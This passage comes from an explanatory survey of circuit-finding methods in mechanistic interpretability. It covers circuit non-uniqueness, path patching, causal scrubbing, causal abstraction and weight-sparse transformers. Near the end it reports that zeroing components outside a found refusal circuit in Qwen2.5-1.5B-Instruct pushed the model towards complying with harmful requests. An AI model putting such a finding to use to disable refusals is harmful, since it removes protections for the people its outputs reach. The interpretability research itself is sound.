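Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that alternative circuits should exist. The argument assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable sets of outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same outputs. With enough circuits, some pair that does so will also have little overlap.

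This shows that two circuits agree, but both could be wrong. To get faithfulness, the theorem separately assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. The fixed contributions also rule out interactions like those at f1 in the toy network. The proof gives each head and MLP a single removable edge, which makes 156 edges and about 10^47 possible circuits in GPT-2 small. If each output number can take 100 distinguishable values, the argument guarantees that two circuits match only when all the test prompts together produce no more than about twenty output numbers.

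Stronger evidence comes from networks small enough to check completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit alone, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

They also tried to explain what each neuron in these circuits does by assigning it a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent gate assignments, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

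They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that behave like the intermediate steps. They tested each match by patching the neurons and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. This didn't single out one algorithm, because they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

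Some of these numbers are high because the test is lenient. A circuit only has to give the right answers, so adding a useless edge to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but this didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

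### Redundancy, noise or a loose question

There are at least three possible reasons why researchers find different circuits for one behaviour. The model may really have several mechanisms, the search may be unreliable, or the requirements may be too weak to determine an answer. Different experiments would support each one:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Redundancy in the model | Removing either circuit leaves the behaviour intact, but removing both destroys it |
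| Noise in the method | Repeated searches disagree about edges with little effect, and combining the searches gives a stable and better circuit |
| A loose question | Stricter metrics, more varied inputs or further interventions make the results converge |

Backup heads, such as the backup name movers in IOI, are one kind of redundancy. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which other parts of the model compensated after they removed an important attention layer. Other redundant parts may be active all the time. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher can measure the second mechanism's contribution before and after removing the first. The contribution rises if the second mechanism is a backup, but can stay the same if it was already active.

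The evidence that whole circuits are redundant in this way is weak. In the copying task, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, so no second route took over. This doesn't quite rule out a second route, since the corrupted signals could have disrupted it. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the model contains independent pathways would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

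Better evidence for noise comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran ACDC on IOI while varying only the order in which it tests the heads within a layer. The searches selected 608 different edges in total, but only 174 appeared in every search. Some of this variation could come from an OR gate rather than noise.

In the copying task, the unstable edges also tended to be less important. Bayat Makou and colleagues separately ranked all edges with EAP-IG and set a cut-off that kept as many edges as the circuit had. Between 59% and 84% of the edges found in only one condition fell below the cut-off, while core edges typically ranked well above it. Keeping only the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

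But noise can't explain the results on small networks, because Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit instead of relying on a search that could go wrong. Those results suggest that the test for a circuit is too loose to single one out. The Edge Pruning results suggest the same, since runs agreed more when their circuits had to match all the model's probabilities. Even then, some pairs of circuits overlapped by only 34%, so a stricter metric solves only part of the problem.

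### Does it matter if the circuit isn't unique?

One view is that non-unique circuits undermine any claim to have found the mechanism. If two circuits with 4% overlap both pass every test, the tests can't show which one the model uses, or whether it uses either. The same doubt applies to a study that reports only one circuit, since the researchers may not have looked for another. Chen and colleagues still consider such circuits meaningful, but regard each as one of many possible ways to perform the task.

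Another view is that an edge list describes a mechanism in too much detail, so many different lists could describe the same algorithm. Results from the copying task support this view. The task's core contained most of the previous token heads and induction heads that Elhage and colleagues' account would predict, and in the 1-billion-parameter model it contained every induction head. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

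Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. This shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but not that they compute it in the same way, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, other researchers have found that the same IOI head can carry different signals for different sentence templates, so even identical circuits may work differently.

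A more pragmatic position is that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it, so having several explanations is harmless if they all do both. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

Whether these circuits all work depends on what they are used for. In the XOR network from the previous section, {v1} and {v2, v4} each reproduce the output perfectly, so either is good enough for predicting it. But both are misleading for controlling the output. Flipping either v1 or v2 in the full network reverses it, yet {v1} leaves out v2 and {v2, v4} leaves out v1.

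## From located paths to an explained mechanism

Even if every search returned the same circuit, the circuit would only locate the behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter, whatever they compute. An edge between two heads could carry a name, a position or a number, and patching the edge shows only that the signal matters. Researchers use other methods to find out what the signal is:

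| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | which tokens a head reads from | what the head takes from them |
| A head's weights | what the head would write after reading a given token | whether later components use it |
| Vocabulary projection | which tokens an output directly makes more or less likely | effects through later components |
| Probe | whether someone can decode a property from an activation | whether the model uses that property |
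| Interchange intervention | whether swapping an activation changes the output as a stated variable would | what else the activation carries |

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, as if that output went straight to the logits. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the model's activations. Probes can succeed by using information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

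### How GPT-2 small completes a range of years

The range-of-years circuit, a benchmark for several search methods, comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien's *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which combined most of these methods. They gave sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to GPT-2 small. On average, the model assigned possible end years (those after the start year) 81.7 percentage points more probability than impossible ones. In the corrupted sentences, the start year ended in 01, so a component that favours later years would favour nearly all end years.

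The first step was to patch each component's direct path to the logits. The largest effects came from head 9.1 and from MLPs 8 to 11, the last four in the model (layers are numbered from zero). An MLP can't read from other positions, so attention heads had to bring it the start year. Patching paths that run through these MLPs showed that head 9.1 provides input to MLP 9, and that six heads in layers 5 to 8 provide input to MLP 8.

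The difference was 72.7 points, about 89% of the original, when only this circuit was clean, and −36.6 points when only the circuit was corrupted. The heads received entirely clean inputs in the first test, so that test did not cover how the start year reaches them.

Path patching had located the paths behind the behaviour, and the other methods suggested what each part does. The attention patterns showed that the heads attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year. Vocabulary projection showed that their outputs promote that number above every other token, so the heads seem to copy the start year to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years after the start year, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the first fifty of those years.

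MLP 8's projection, by contrast, peaked at the start year itself and showed no preference for later years. Corrupting its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, but corrupting its paths through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. Vocabulary projection can't detect this kind of indirect contribution.

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Corrupting most of these one at a time had almost no effect. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it can't move the cut-off between invalid and valid years by itself. But the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern.

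How the MLPs work out the cut-off remained unexplained. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, showed the start years laid out in order in the MLPs' inputs, like a number line that the MLPs could use. But there is little evidence that the model depends on this layout. Removing those directions hardly changed the model's performance, and even removing all the information about the start year that a linear probe could find in the heads' output only reduced the difference from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

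Finding the paths also didn't establish whether the circuit compares numbers or looks up memorised answers. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. But it was also active for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the model wrongly predicted later years. For "1732 is smaller than 17", the model used different components and repeated the 32. Knowing the paths helps to explain the first mistake, but the same paths could implement either a comparison or a lookup table.

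### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed causal scrubbing, a test for claims about what components compute, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. If a component carries only one piece of information, replacing its activation with its activation on any other input that shares that information should not change the output. For example, if a node only detects whether a number is even, its activations on any two even numbers should be interchangeable.

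A hypothesis consists of a simplified graph, a function for each of its nodes, and a mapping from those nodes to components of the network. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input.
2. For each component that feeds the output and appears in the hypothesis, pick a random input that gives the matching node the same value as the reference input does.
3. Compute the component's activation for the chosen input, treating that input as the new reference and repeating step 2 for everything that feeds the component.
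4. Give every signal that the hypothesis leaves out its value from an unrelated random input.
5. Compare the result with the model's normal performance, averaged over many reference inputs.

Path patching is the special case where the hypothesis makes no claim about what the important nodes compute. Each important path must then keep the exact reference input, and all other paths get the counterfactual input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this restriction leaves only the question of whether a path matters.

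The toy network has an example of a false claim that this restriction prevents a path test from rejecting. Suppose we claim that f1 only signals whether x is above 4/3, and that the size of its output is irrelevant. The inputs 2 and 3 are both above 4/3, so under this claim f1's output on one can replace its output on the other. When x = 2, f1 gives 2 and the network's output is 8. If we replace f1's output with its output for x = 3, which is 5, the network's output becomes 11, so causal scrubbing rejects the claim. A path test can't reject it, because a hypothesis that lists all four paths as important scores 100% regardless of what f1 is claimed to compute.

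Causal scrubbing is much weaker at catching hypotheses that are too cautious. The hypothesis that every component carries the entire input always passes, because the only replacement it allows is the original activation. A hypothesis that permits many swaps therefore has an advantage only if the researcher also values simplicity. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes two early applications, to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

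### Causal abstraction

Scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change it, and the hypothesis has to predict the new output. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task with named variables, and pairs each variable V with a component C of the network. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input, but gives C the activation it has on a second input, the source. The researcher does the same to V in the small model, and the two results should match:

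network's output on the base input, with C taken from the source = small model's output on the base input, with V taken from the source

If this holds for every pair of inputs and every set of variables, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network. Intervening in the network and then translating the result into the small model's terms gives the same result as translating first and then intervening. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers use a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy. In its simplest form, the score is the share of interventions for which the two outputs agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces it to work by Geiger and colleagues from 2021 onwards.

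An interchange intervention is the same operation as an activation patch, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using the two terms as synonyms. Ordinary patching measures how much the output changes, while causal abstraction specifies what the output should change to.

For example, the range-of-years heads might carry the whole two-digit start year or only its first digit. Both claims name the same heads and paths, so a path test gives them the same score. An interchange test can distinguish them by running the model on a sentence whose start year is 1732 and replacing the heads' outputs with those from a sentence whose start year is 1738. The cut-off should move from 32 to 38 if the heads carry both digits, and nothing should change if they carry only the first. Causal scrubbing could also reject the first-digit claim, which implies that this swap is harmless, but only the interchange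 test checks for the predicted move to 38.

A negative result can mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the early work, in which researchers had to decide which pairings of variables and components to test. Distributed alignment search reduces this guesswork. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it uses gradients to find interventions spread across a representation, so a variable doesn't need to occupy particular neurons.

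The researcher still has to supply the small causal model, and more than one may seem to fit. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of how the same model performs the same algorithmic task.

### Reading a circuit from the answer

Researchers normally find a circuit first and then work out what its signals mean. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) reverse this order. They start with the model's representation of the answer's meaning and look for components that write it. They hypothesise that an answer token, even when the model processes it alone, activates the components that would produce it as an answer.

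Suppose the right answer is "Paris" and the wrong one is "Rome". They run the model on each token separately and subtract the two vectors at the last layer, which gives an answer direction. They then run the clean and corrupted prompts and score each component:

score = (component's clean output − its corrupted output) · (answer direction, scaled to length 1)

This resembles vocabulary projection, except that the direction comes from the model's processing of the answer tokens rather than the unembedding matrix. The method scores edges by calculating how much of the relevant signal in each head's query, key and value comes from each earlier component, and passing importance back from the last layer to the first. It needs no gradients, but it does involve some intervention, because it recomputes each head with mixtures of clean and corrupted queries, keys and values.

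The circuits Saurez and colleagues found were nearly as good as those found with gradients. For IOI in GPT-2 small, their distance from the model's behaviour (CMD) was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG had the lower distance in all eleven combinations of model and task, though often by only a few hundredths. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Saurez and colleagues considered only the final token position and ignored layer normalisation, which may account for part of the gap.

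If these directions really carry the behaviour, changing them should change the output. On IOI, replacing the right answer's direction with the wrong one's reduced the probability of the right name to 0.014, while patching in corrupted activations reduced it to zero. The researchers also steered Llama-3.2-1B towards five emotions by changing 25 heads, and used a separate classifier to check the resulting text:

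| Emotion | Asking for it in the prompt | Steering | Factual accuracy when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Sadness | 53.1% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Surprise | 32.7% | 79.6% | 93% |
| Disgust | 75.5% | 67.3% | 78% |
| Anger | 55.1% | 24.5% | 96% |

Steering worked better on average than a written instruction, at 69.8% against 53.1%, but it was much worse for anger. It also had side effects, such as the model naming the telephone's inventor as "Alexander Bonniweeper" when steered towards sadness. The results show that the directions affect emotion, but they provide little evidence that these particular heads form the circuit, because the comparison did not include the same change at other heads.

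### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train the model so that its circuits are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. In these circuits, each remaining weight is an edge, and the nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream.

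Each of the 20 tasks used to test the models offers a choice between two continuations. The circuit for a task is the smallest set of nodes found that keeps the loss below a target when all other nodes are fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either type, and the sign of another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the quote by using the first neuron's signal as its key, and copies the quote's type to the end of the string by using the second neuron's signal as its value.

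A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another applies a threshold to this average. Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from this mechanism. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average, so that the model closes a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average, so that the model uses only one. Both predictions were right, and the second mistake occurred in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

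These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

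### Readable circuits can still be wrong

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the main result in small models trained on simple stories, but also showed why the test is imperfect. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", compared with around 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

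Other circuits performed the task through a different mechanism from the full model's. In one, the head that reads the name attended equally to every token, while in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes hardly responded to anything except names. Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.

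The clearest failure came from a simplified version of IOI, in which the model chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the two names had different genders. A circuit could succeed on these by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and many of the successful runs found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

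Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but ones with about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, not sparse training, and they don't undermine the bracket predictions, which held up in the full model.

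*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have understandable individual roles, which isn't true of dense models.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes an ordinary trained model and trains it further so that one behaviour depends on fewer parts. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's circuits for the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the further training, the same search did worse than EAP-IG in 29 of 32 cases, so the improvement came from changing the model. The smaller circuits make it practical to test every pair of components, but they explain the altered model and not necessarily the original, as with the retrained sparse-attention model.

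### Using circuits to change a model

Someone who wants to compress or retrain a model might expect a faithful circuit to show which parts matter. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a set of yes-or-no questions. They removed the 30% of the model that each method ranked as least important:

| Ranking method | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the loss, not circuit-based) | 102.7% |
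| IBCircuit (learned mask) | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% |
| EAP | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% |
| Random | 51.9% |

EAP-IG did little better than chance. Across ten ranking methods, those whose circuits scored higher on faithfulness tended to do worse at pruning (rank correlation −0.78). That figure comes from one model and one task, and the relationship changed sign on others. The mismatch may arise because tests with corrupted inputs don't detect components that behave the same on the original and corrupted prompts, so a circuit can leave out components that a pruned model may need to work.

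Storing less important parts at lower numerical precision gave a different result. Faithfulness measured by removing components predicted how much accuracy the model kept (correlation 0.73), but faithfulness measured with corrupted inputs didn't. Seth and colleagues suggest that removal resembles the damage from low precision more closely than corrupted inputs do.

Using a circuit to choose which parameters to fine-tune gave no advantage. Seth and colleagues compared updating only the 30% of parameters ranked highest using a circuit with updating a random 30%. Averaged over 16 combinations of method and model, the difference in accuracy was −0.1 percentage points. Both approaches preserved the model's general language ability better than updating every parameter did, so the benefit came from freezing most of the model.

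They also looked for a circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit they found contained 256 of the model's 364 heads and MLPs, so it hardly narrowed down where the behaviour comes from. When the components outside the circuit had corrupted values, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When those components were set to zero, the model leaned towards complying with harmful requests, even more than the full model does with harmless ones. An engineer who relied on the 85% result and zeroed those components to isolate refusal could have disabled it.

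### How large the models are

Most of the detailed explanations above concern small models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested hypotheses about whole paths in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues studied circuits made of edges in CodeLlama-13B, which appears to be the largest model of known size studied this way.

Attribution graphs have been used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published, but Ameisen and colleagues checked only selected paths on individual prompts.

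Weight-sparse training gives the most detailed explanations but works only at a small scale. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they don't expect the method to explain a frontier model completely. They suggest training a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.
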